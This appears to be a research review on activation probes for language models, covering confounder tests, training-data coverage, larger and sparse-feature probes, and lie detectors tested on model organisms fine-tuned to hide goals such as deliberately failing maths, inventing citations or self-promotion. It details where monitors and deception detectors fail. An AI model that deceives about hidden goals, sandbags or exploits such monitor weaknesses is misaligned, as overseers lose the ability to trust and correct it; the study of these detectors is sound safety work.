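A confounder test can prove that a probe's score depends on more than the concept if it changes only the confounder. This is hard to guarantee with text. When Klein used two language models to check human-written edits to restaurant reviews, they accepted only 41%. Among accepted edits that added or removed a negation, language-model readers still judged that 12 to 22% had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had damaged the text.

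A probe's failure on a test does not show that the model lacks the concept. Jayabahu's ally-trained probe failed even though the secret bit was still readable, though perhaps only as a copy from the prompt. In another experiment, Gemma-2-9B had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both contexts stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests it was reading a result the model had computed.

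Passing a test rules out only the confounder that the researchers thought of, and only in the form they tested. Klein calls passing "necessary evidence, not construct validity", where construct validity means that a score measures what it is named after. Passing also does not show whether the model uses the direction.

Confounder tests are still useful for choosing between probes that look equally good. For the restaurant reviews, Klein compared two ways of choosing a probe, first by overall AUROC and then by performance on reviews where opinions of the food and the service differed. On Qwen2.5-7B, the second method reduced the effect of the food edits from 69% to 54% of the distance between the classes and lowered AUROC by 0.012. When the candidates included probes trained after removing the direction for food, the effect fell to 34%, and AUROC was only 0.007 lower.

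## Whether wider data, larger probes or sparse features close the gap

Von Klinski and colleagues repaired a truth probe by adding a new kind of training example while keeping the probe linear. Testing whether repairs like this work in general would help show why probes fail. Wider data should help most if the probe learned the wrong direction, while larger probes or sparse features should help most if simple probes cannot detect the concept. If the label covers several unrelated states, wider data should help only with the kinds of example the training data includes.

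### More examples and more kinds of example

Checkervarty compared linear probes on Gemma-3-27B for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each concept had four to six test sets, fourteen in total. Four language models wrote the training conversations from either a general description of the concept or a detailed one that also listed the kinds of conversation in the test sets. The table gives average AUROCs.

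| Training data | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 590 conversations, general description | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 590 conversations, detailed description | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| The test distributions themselves | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Describing the target closed about half the gap for two of the concepts but almost none of it for harmful replies. Adding more examples of the same sort did not have the same effect. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote the instruction data from the general description, AUROC peaked at 0.778 with 80 conversations and fell to 0.712 with 590.

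To find out what wider data contribute, Checkervarty fitted each learning curve with

A(n) = L + (U − L)/(1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ)

Here A(n) is the AUROC after n training examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets the curve's steepness. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples at which the AUROC has risen halfway from L to U.

For the coverage test, Checkervarty labeled every training example with the test set it resembles, which gives four or six kinds of example per concept. For each test set, Checkervarty trained probes on only the matching kind, on all kinds mixed, and on all kinds except the matching one. The table gives medians, first for generated conversations and then for real ones.

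| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, own kind only | 7 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 11 / 17 |
| Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | 8 / 16 | 18 / 20 | 117 / 75 |
| Share of the gain kept without own kind | 95% / 95% | 90% / 76% | 67% / 51% |
| AUROC, trained on one kind and tested on the others | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

For every concept, a probe quickly learns any single kind of example, but concepts differ in how much training on one kind helps with the others. For high-stakes situations, training on almost any kind works. For instruction following, a probe needs about five times as many mixed examples as examples of the right kind, close to the six times it would need if training on one kind did not help with the others at all.

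The likely reason is what the labels describe. The high-stakes sets include chatbot conversations, clinical documents, doctor-patient dialogues, and records of a model using software tools, but in all of them the stakes depend on the subject matter, such as a serious illness. Whether a reply follows an instruction depends on how the reply relates to the request, and the six test sets contain different failures. In one, the model refuses a harmless question. In others, it contradicts a document, embellishes a text, or repeats its previous answer after the question has changed. Refusals use distinctive words, whereas an answer that contradicts a document reads like any other answer. Consistent with this, a probe trained on real refusals scored near chance on the other five sets.

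Easier tests may also partly explain the high-stakes result. All six instruction sets and three of the four harmful-reply sets pair a good and a bad reply to the same prompt, so a probe that tracks only the topic scores at chance. The high-stakes sets contain separately rated conversations, so a probe that detects alarming topics could do well on every kind of conversation.

These results suggest that linear probes can read the concept, since a single linear probe for instruction following averaged 0.97 with 300 real examples of all six kinds. It is harder to say whether the kinds share an internal state. In two invented networks, a joint probe scored 1 on an unseen dataset when truth was stored in one shared direction and 0.5 when it was stored in separate directions. High-stakes probes behave much like the first network. Instruction probes fall between the two, keeping about half of their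 gain on a kind of real example they have never seen. That could mean that the failures share only part of their representation, or that five kinds of training example are too few to stop the probe from relying on cues specific to each.

The difference-of-means directions for separate kinds of high-stakes situations were as close to right angles as those for separate kinds of instruction following. Yet the directions classified one another's generated examples with an AUROC of 0.95 for high-stakes situations and 0.82 for instruction following, so the angles between them would not have revealed the difference.

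Checkervarty turns the last row of the table into a rule for budgeting data. If a concept has K kinds and a probe trained on one kind scores T on the others, the mixture needs roughly

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a single kind. For real instruction data this gives 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1, compared with a measured 4.7. The estimate was within a factor of two for 12 of 14 test sets with real examples and 8 of 13 with generated ones. A developer can compute it before seeing any deployment data, but has to know what kinds to expect.

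### Training on text from another source

Generated conversations have another weakness that wider coverage does not fix. A probe trained on enough real examples of its own kind reached 0.99 to 1.00 on every test set, while the typical instruction probe trained on generated examples of the same kind levelled off at 0.84. Checkervarty concludes that the generated examples misrepresent these failures, so adding more of them would not help.

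Most such training data are also off-policy, meaning that the monitored model did not write the text. As Checkervarty reports, Kirch and colleagues found in *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation* (2026) that the effect of the method used to generate the data "varies greatly by behaviour". The method matters most for behaviours defined by the intent behind a response, and less for those recognizable from its surface form. Deception is defined by intent, so a probe trained on another model's lies may learn what those lies look like without learning anything about the monitored model's intent. Kirch and colleagues also conclude that closing the gap between domains may require much more diverse training data.

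Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested how much generated text helps when real examples are scarce. They started with 1 to 10 real spam emails and had GPT-4o-mini write more. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positive examples this way raised AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing the number 10-fold or 20-fold made the probes worse. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the probes had begun to learn GPT-4o-mini's style, and some of the generated emails were nearly identical.

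Adding many ordinary emails as negative examples improved probes on other emails but barely helped on text messages. With at most 10 positive examples, the added emails raised AUROC by 0.045 on other emails and by 0.012 on text messages. With 50 to 150 positive examples, they lowered AUROC on text messages by 0.011. More data from one source can therefore improve a probe on that source without helping it generalize.

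### Larger probes

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether larger probes help with lies of different types. They trained probes on true and false replies, including 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The tests came from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open models produced themselves:

- the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human;
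- the model denies knowing the user's gender, which its fine-tuning taught it to keep secret;
- the model gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about a dangerous subject;
- the model denies knowing how to carry out a hazardous task.

One of the more structured probes first reduces the activations to two dimensions, one for truth and one for whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Another adds a quadratic term, which lets it respond to pairs of coordinates. The follow-up probe is linear, but it reads the activations after the user asks whether the last response was deceptive and the model's answer is fixed as "No". The table shows AUROCs for probes two-thirds of the way through the layers of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B.

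| Probe | False self-description | Gender secret | Wrong answer | Denied knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Two-dimensional | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Quadratic | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Follow-up, source-trained | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Follow-up, target-trained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The extra capacity did not help. Averaged over this layer and an earlier one, the quadratic probe scored 0.42, the linear one 0.47 and the two-dimensional one 0.48. The last two rows are the clearest comparison because both probes are linear and use the same activations. Averaged over both layers, the follow-up probe scored 0.41 when trained on the source and 0.93 when trained on the target, so most of the loss comes from transfer.

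The scores near 0.13 also suggest that the probe's direction was badly chosen, since reversing it would give an AUROC of about 0.87. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents fabrications and denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. A confounder could explain the reversal just as well. If the source data taught the probe that cautious replies are honest, it would rank a false denial as more honest than a true admission. The probe trained on the target data might likewise be detecting denials rather than lies, so its score of 0.95 does not establish that the model has a readable state for lying.

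These scores can make a larger probe look better than it is. On Gemma-2-27B, the quadratic probe scored 0.54 on denied knowledge and the linear probe scored 0.35. But the quadratic probe's score is closer to chance (0.5), and reversing the linear probe's ranking would raise its score to 0.65.

Moustafa and colleagues also varied the type of lie (fabrication, omission or exaggeration) in the linear probe's training data. No single type was best on every test, and a mixture of all three was never best. The mixture came from a single dataset, while the test lies differed in setting and motive, so this result does not necessarily contradict the case for wider data. Moustafa and colleagues propose training specialized probes and using a gate to choose between them, although a gated mixture did not help when Azizian and colleagues tried it on probes for truth.

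Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, got a better result from larger probes, with far more training data. They started with a linear probe and added polynomial terms up to the fifth degree:

s(x) = w · x + b + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ · x)ᵏ, with k from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64

Each term in the polynomial probe projects the activation onto a learned direction u and raises the result to the power k. The probe had about 1.4 million parameters, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe. Oldfield and colleagues trained both on roughly 69,000 prompts labelled harmful or harmless and tested them on other datasets at the same threshold.

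| | Linear | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, detection rate | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| ToxicChat, false positive rate | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| OpenAI moderation data, detection rate | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| OpenAI moderation data, false positive rate | 32.6% | 32.0% |

At a false positive rate of 8.0% on ToxicChat, the polynomial probe separates the classes better than the linear probe. The linear probe would need a stricter threshold to reach that rate, which could only reduce its detection rate below 78.7%. But without a linear probe trained on ToxicChat, we can't tell whether the gain came from using information that linear probes cannot or from finding a solution that happens to transfer better.

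Neither larger probes nor wider data can remove the errors that arise because the datasets in these tests disagree about what counts as harmful. This disagreement changes the relation between activation and label from one dataset to another. For example, the polynomial probe flagged "Show me some bikini wallpapers", which ToxicChat labels as harmless. Oldfield and colleagues consider the flag reasonable under the standard the probe had learned.

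The two papers also differ in the model, the degree of the polynomial and, most importantly, the amount of data, so they don't show that larger probes work for harmful requests but not for lies. A flexible probe trained on 1,000 conversations can fit accidental patterns in their source that would average out over 69,000 prompts, and Oldfield and colleagues did not test small datasets. A fair test of capacity would train linear and nonlinear probes on the same target examples. The wrong answers to dangerous questions in Moustafa and colleagues' results are the most promising case for this test, because even the linear probe trained on target examples reached only 0.82 there.

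David and colleagues compared five probe designs on the same 29 public datasets of malicious and ordinary prompts. The designs ranged from a linear probe on one token to small networks that read the whole message. AUROC was 0.998 when training included examples from every dataset, but it fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 across the five designs when they left out one dataset at a time. Neither larger probes nor training on 28 datasets closed the gap. Most of the variation depended on which dataset they left out. This fits Checkervarty's finding that coverage matters more than volume.

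### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The strength of each direction in the sum is called a feature, and many features respond to something recognizable, such as mentions of living rooms.

Probing sparse autoencoder features could help for two reasons. If concepts overlap in the activations, the autoencoder might separate them. And if a probe fails because it relies on many weak cues, restricting it to a few meaningful features might prevent that. An improvement alone would therefore not show which problem had caused the failure.

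Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that sparse probes often generalized worse to shifted data than ordinary logistic regression on the activations. They built sparse probes for 113 classification tasks by converting each activation into sparse autoencoder features, keeping those whose average differed most between the two classes, and fitting a logistic regression to them. They tested eight of the probes on shifted data, which included text translated into another language, names with altered spelling, cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and harder versions of grammar and logic tasks.

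One possible reason was that the sparse probes relied on irrelevant features. To check, Kantamneni and colleagues had one language model describe the eight main features for a task and another rank them by relevance. On two of three tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift.

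The relevant features were too narrow. For example, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the training data but broader than what the feature detected.

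Readable features did help expose confounders. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a feature that responded mainly to punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82. AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and human ones with a space. An ordinary probe could reveal the same problem, though, because it also responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it on other text.

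Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information available. They searched for single sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 that predicted this for questions about a passage. The best were about 80% accurate, compared with about 90% for a linear probe. They then tested both on four other datasets, including equations with missing values and questions about the ages of famous and non-famous people.

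A few sparse features matched the linear probe on another set of passage questions, and a few did well on the celebrity questions, where the linear probe did badly. Most features did not transfer consistently, and none of the top features did well on a set of yes/no questions. Combining several features improved accuracy on the source dataset, but the combination did no better on the other datasets than the best single feature.

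Heindrich and colleagues also found good features for several of the other datasets when they searched with labels from those datasets, but these were not the features they had selected using the source data. Yoo and Skapars had the same difficulty with principal components of deception data. Useful components existed, but choosing them depended heavily on target labels. Both results support the view that source data lead to the wrong choice. However, the evidence from single features is weaker than it looks, because among 131,000 features, some are likely to match the labels of any one dataset because of a confounder.

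Two papers from 2026 also found no advantage for sparse features. On Gemma-2-27B, Moustafa and colleagues' linear probes averaged 0.50 across the four types of lie on activations and 0.48 on sparse features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found a larger difference with images. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a linear classifier scored about 0.998 on the original representation, and the best combinations of sparse features scored 0.897 and 0.752. Some of the difference may be due to an uneven comparison, because the linear classifier had more help from labels and was scored on its training data.

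Superposition may still hide concepts from linear probes, even though sparse autoencoders failed to close the gap. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found on synthetic data that decoding worked with the true dictionary but failed with a learned one, so the learned dictionaries may be the problem. But in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, linear probes on the same activations often generalized better than probes on sparse features, so in those cases the activations contained a linear direction that transferred better.

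## From instructed lies to hidden goals

Researchers train most lie probes on models that a prompt has told to lie. But developers fear a model that acquires a goal in training and lies to hide it, with nothing in the prompt to reveal the lie. Researchers have no real examples of a highly capable model doing this, so they instead test probes on scenarios that reward lying without asking for it and on models trained to keep a secret.

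### Instructions and incentives

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research described the best-known probe of this kind in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which reused their method, describes how it works. Each training example pairs a short factual statement with a system prompt telling the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. A logistic regression learns to identify which instruction the model received from its activations. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they cut the last five words of each statement and trained on the last five remaining tokens. At test time, the probe's score is averaged over the reply's tokens, and the threshold is meant to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests.

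Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on role-playing and on scenarios where the model deceives without being told to, such as hiding insider trading. On the role-playing data, Cooney and colleagues found that the probe's detection rate at 1% false positives dropped from at least 96% to 73.2%. This drop came from how the threshold was set. The method is to average the score over each ordinary reply and set the threshold so that 1% of these averages exceed it. The released code instead pooled the tokens of all the replies and set the threshold so that 1% of the token scores exceeded it.

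Long replies count for more in such a pool because they contain more tokens. Suppose 98 ordinary replies have 200 tokens each, with every token scoring 0, and two replies have five tokens each, with every token scoring 10. The 99th percentile of the token scores is 0, but the 99th percentile of the reply averages is 10. Something similar may have happened here, since the pooled threshold was evidently too lenient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small changes, such as using another layer, could greatly change the detection rate.

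Luikham tested whether probes transfer between instructed deception and spontaneous deception, where Llama-3.1-70B has a reason to deceive but is not told to. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, compared with 1.000 for a probe trained on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception.

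Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also finds the more obvious traces of instructed deception. A confounder could also explain the asymmetry. The instructed data, unlike the spontaneous data, contain orders to deceive. Such an order comes with every deceptive reply and with no honest one, so a probe can score perfectly on the instructed data by detecting the order.

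Instructed and spontaneous deception seem to have partly similar internal representations. The difference-of-means directions from the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.011 by chance. But probes that had to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart transferred badly from instructed to spontaneous deception, correctly identifying 99.5% of honest replies but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. The spontaneous lies also still depended on an incentive in the prompt, so we can infer little from them about lies that come from training.

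### Many kinds of lie

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), from which Moustafa and colleagues took their test lies, covers a much wider range. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie. Two of the datasets come from model organisms, models that researchers train to have a known flaw. One organism keeps the user's gender secret, and the other gives false answers when a trigger appears in the prompt.

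Probes trained on instructed honesty and dishonesty had balanced accuracy near chance on most of the datasets. A language model that judged the transcripts did best overall, but it could not detect false denials of hazardous knowledge, because those transcripts don't show what the model being judged knows.

On these denials, the benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B, which read layer 20, had an AUROC of 0.12. Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe at layer 40 and got 0.936, so the low score does not show that the model represents these lies as the reverse of other lies. The layer-40 probe still flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold.

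Much of the 0.936 score also comes from wording. Nearly all the lies deny knowledge, while most of the honest replies claim it, so checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read exactly "I do not know the answer." The probe's AUROC on these replies was 0.779, and about one in 40 random directions scored above 0.733. A modest signal remains when the wording is the same, but the lies and honest denials still answer different questions.

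### Organisms with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that many model organisms may not be lying. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may now believe it, or may have learned only to say the words.

They surveyed seven families of open organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For example, one organism trained to treat the user as female still assumed a male user in 23% of cases on new tasks. Llama-3.3-70B, the usual base for such organisms, also seems poor at reporting on itself. Before any special training, it falsely confessed to four hidden behaviours in 17.5 to 20% of answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

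Cooney and colleagues trained their own organisms on those two models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which reason in writing before they answer. There are seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, promoting itself over other models and deliberately failing maths questions asked in English. They left out one combination that did not lie consistently enough, which gives 13 organisms. For each behaviour they

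1. wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and telling the model to deny it when asked;
2. collected replies to about 2,000 questions under that prompt;
3. had another model edit the replies to make them more consistent;
4. removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the result.

To verify the models' beliefs, the researchers kept only replies where the written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, for instance that the user is female and the model should deny knowing it. But fine-tuning had taught the models to write such reasoning, so it might not reflect what drives their answers. The researchers also tested some organisms on new tasks that depend on the belief without mentioning it, such as translating a sentence into French, where word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on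 Qwen 3.6. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, including some disguised as interview puzzles.

They tested four detectors:

- the Apollo probe, trained on instructed honesty and dishonesty;
- their own Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the model's answer to that question;
- a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes/no questions after a reply and uses the probabilities of the answers;
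- a language model that judges the conversation, including the written reasoning.

For comparison, they built a test of instructed lying from trivia questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. It uses 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71). Lies by the trained organisms were much harder to detect. The table shows medians.

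| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe fairly often scores the organisms' lies higher than honest answers, but its balanced accuracy is close to chance. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. Much of the shortfall in accuracy therefore seems to come from using a threshold that was set on ordinary requests.

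Fine-tuning is also not the only cause of the failures. Cooney and colleagues gave Qwen 3.5 27B, without fine-tuning, the system prompts for the gender organisms to make it keep the same secret. The Apollo probe's AUROC was already down to 0.68, so it detects this kind of lie poorly even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.90 to 0.93 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning causes its losses on the fine-tuned version.

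The judge that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms, but the test favours it because the researchers had kept only lies that were evident from the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues describe a more general circularity. To show that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes the opposite of what it said, which is itself a form of lie detection. A test set can therefore contain only lies that some method already detects. Cooney and colleagues don't know whether making a belief detectable by one method also makes it easier to detect with others, but if it does, these tests underestimate how hard lie detection is.

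How much these results matter depends on what lie detectors are used for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among several in an audit. A moderate signal is enough for that, even if the detector responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying specifically. The strong hope is that a detector will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as the claim that there is less than a 5% chance the model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. They conclude that the weak hope remains plausible but that current detectors are far from meeting the strong one.

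### A larger dataset and a larger probe

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the safety research group FAR.AI, reports much better results on some of the same organisms. The researchers trained probes to detect any statement a model believes to be false, whatever the model's intent. Their FIBS dataset contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, which differ in subject or format. The falsehoods contradict something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so researchers can label them without testing each model's beliefs.

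About three quarters of the transcripts add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a "Yes" or "No" reply to an existing conversation. Either reply can follow an honest or a deceptive answer. "Yes" is false after a deceptive answer and "No" is false after an honest one, so the label is the exclusive-or of the first answer's honesty and the reply. A linear probe can read the label only if the model has already computed this combination.

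Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four kinds of probe. The simplest averages linear probes from several layers, each of which reads a single token. The largest, called the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and from every token of the final exchange. At test time they usually append "Did you respond truthfully?" and score both possible replies:

contrast = s(conversation, "Yes") − s(conversation, "No")

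Anything that moves both scores equally, such as the topic of the conversation, cancels out.

They measured how more training data affects probes on agents that carry out a task for a user. In half the runs, the agent also had a secret instruction to pursue a side task. Going from 39,000 training examples to the full set raised AUROC for every probe on the three largest models, mostly by 0.01 or less, with no clear sign of levelling off. With the number of examples fixed at 39,000, changing the number of families moved average AUROC by at most 0.005. This differs from Checkervarty's results, where coverage mattered more than volume, perhaps because a single FIBS family is already quite varied. Because the side task is an instruction in the prompt, the experiment does not show how much data it takes to detect trained lies.

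For hidden goals, the researchers used the Qwen 3.6 versions of Cooney and colleagues' seven organisms and added one of their own. The false denials are about the organism's own goal, and the true denials are about goals it does not have. The researchers removed the written reasoning before scoring. The "Own reply" column uses the probabilities the organism assigns to admitting or denying that it lied, without a probe. The last column shows the share of lies that the axial probe detected at a 2% false positive rate.

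| Hidden behaviour | Linear, AUROC | Axial, AUROC | Own reply, AUROC | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects animal welfare | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Fails maths questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
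| Assumes the user is male | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |

The separation is nearly perfect only for the last organism, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves. It steers enterprise customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and denies doing so, but it behaves like the original model with free customers. The system prompts for the two cases differ by only one line. When the organism denied the goal to free customers, the probe flagged 2% of the denials, compared with 94% for enterprise customers, and the probe's AUROC fell to 0.745. The wording of a denial therefore can't explain the result.

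Another possible confounder is that every lie is about the organism's own goal and every honest denial is about something else, so a probe might detect questions about a trained goal rather than lies. The Bird Labs organism admits its goal when given a password. If the probe scored those admissions as honest, that would be good evidence against this explanation.

The probe did worst on the maths organism, with an AUROC of 0.63. This rose to 0.93 when the previous turn contained an example of the organism's bad maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues infer that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal until it sees the example. But the example also puts evidence of the behaviour into the conversation, which makes the denial more like the falsehoods in the training data.

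The same probes also detected falsehoods that no researcher had trained into the models. Some open models from Chinese developers give false answers to politically sensitive questions. All four kinds of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on these answers, except on the smallest model. The test used only answers that a judge rated clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, and the two groups differ in content, so wording may account for part of the score.

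### Why the results differ

The two papers' results are closer than they look, because Cooney and colleagues emphasize balanced accuracy at a threshold set on ordinary requests, while Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasize AUROC. At a 2% false positive rate, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of lies, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.69, compared with a median of 0.65 for the Did-You-Lie probe. But the axial probe had an advantage, because its threshold came from each organism's own honest answers. A looser threshold would raise its balanced accuracy but cause more false alarms.

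A real difference in ranking remains. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probes on the seven shared behaviours, taking some of the Did-You-Lie figures from a chart. The single-layer linear probes were also trained on FIBS, and their ranges cover four layers.

| Hidden behaviour, AUROC | Did-You-Lie | Axial | Single-layer linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | about 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.81 to 0.92 |
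| Maths | about 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.79 |
| The four others | about 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.72 to 0.80 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.74 to 0.86 |

Hollinsworth and colleagues scored the denial directly here, so contrast scoring does not explain this gap. Probe capacity does seem to matter. The larger design accounts for about half of the 0.19 gap at the linear probe's best layer and all of it at the worst layer. With the follow-up question and contrast scoring, however, the averaged linear probes did about as well as the axial probe, with medians of 0.90 and 0.91. The question may make the model do the comparison that a larger probe would otherwise have to do.

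The rest of the gap, at most about 0.11, could come from the training data. The Did-You-Lie probe was trained on questions about which country a city is in, which are much less varied than FIBS. But more varied data did not help in a similar experiment, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026). Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, using lies the models themselves had told. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, and adding more types to the training data did not improve the results on those other types.

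The models wrote the lies themselves, so off-policy text can't explain that failure. It might be due to the labels, about a quarter of which changed when a second model checked them. Hopkins and colleagues also fine-tuned whole models instead of training probes, and used about 5,000 examples at a time, far fewer than FIBS provides.

The model's written reasoning is another possible cause. In the direct comparison, the reasoning was still in context during the denial. Because it states the secret, the axial probe may partly have been detecting that the denial contradicted earlier text, which is what FIBS trains it to do. On the two gender organisms, the probe averaged 0.95 in that comparison, but 0.82 with the reasoning removed and the follow-up question added.

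The two studies also used different organisms and honest examples. Cooney and colleagues averaged results over both Qwen models, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used only Qwen 3.6, where the gender organisms showed their trained belief more consistently. For honest examples, Cooney and colleagues used answers to control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used denials of other organisms' goals.

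To settle the matter, researchers would need to change one of these factors at a time. They would train both probe designs on both datasets, then score the same transcripts from all 13 organisms, with and without the reasoning and with and without contrast scoring. They would set every threshold using the same ordinary conversations. A probe trained on the target data would show how much of the remaining loss is due to transfer. In Moustafa and colleagues' tests on an earlier gender organism, transfer accounted for nearly all of the loss.

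The comparison also needs baselines. On Llama's gender organism in Liars' Bench, about one random direction in 40 has an AUROC above 0.824, so a high score on a single organism can be weak evidence for a probe. The organism's own reply is an even more important baseline. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, its median AUROC of 0.91 matched the axial probe's. A probe would be more useful on organisms trained to give a convincing "Yes" when asked whether they were truthful, but neither set of researchers trained organisms to evade their detectors.

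Aletheia's Quest, a public competition in July 2026, came close to providing a common test. Teams tried to detect lies told by fine-tuned versions of three model families. EleutherAI, a research group that took part, reports that the organizers' three baseline probes averaged AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.64 on the validation data, with Did-You-Lie the lowest. Each of the five linear probes that EleutherAI tested ranked lies below honest replies on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Al Zami and colleagues later measured an AUROC of 0.784 on eight of the competition's ten held-out datasets for a probe trained on instructed honesty and dishonesty. Running the FIBS probes on the same data would show whether their advantage extends to organisms from other model families.

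## What probes can tell a monitor about deception and values

Developers already run probes on live traffic, mostly to catch users who want help with something harmful rather than models that lie. Misuse is the easier target because an expert can usually label a request by reading it. These probes still fail on new kinds of data, and their developers have had to handle very long inputs and very rare positive cases, which laboratory tests often leave out.

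### Misuse probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts. To make long test prompts, they placed a request before, after or among whole code repositories, up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99.1% of the attack requests in these long prompts. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.9%.

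To illustrate the cause, suppose a prompt contains 100 harmful tokens that each score 10, and every other token scores −1. Suppose also that the attention probe gives each harmful token 1,000 times the weight of any other token.

| Way of combining tokens | Score, 1,000 tokens | Score, 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Attention (softmax weights) | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 10 | 10 |

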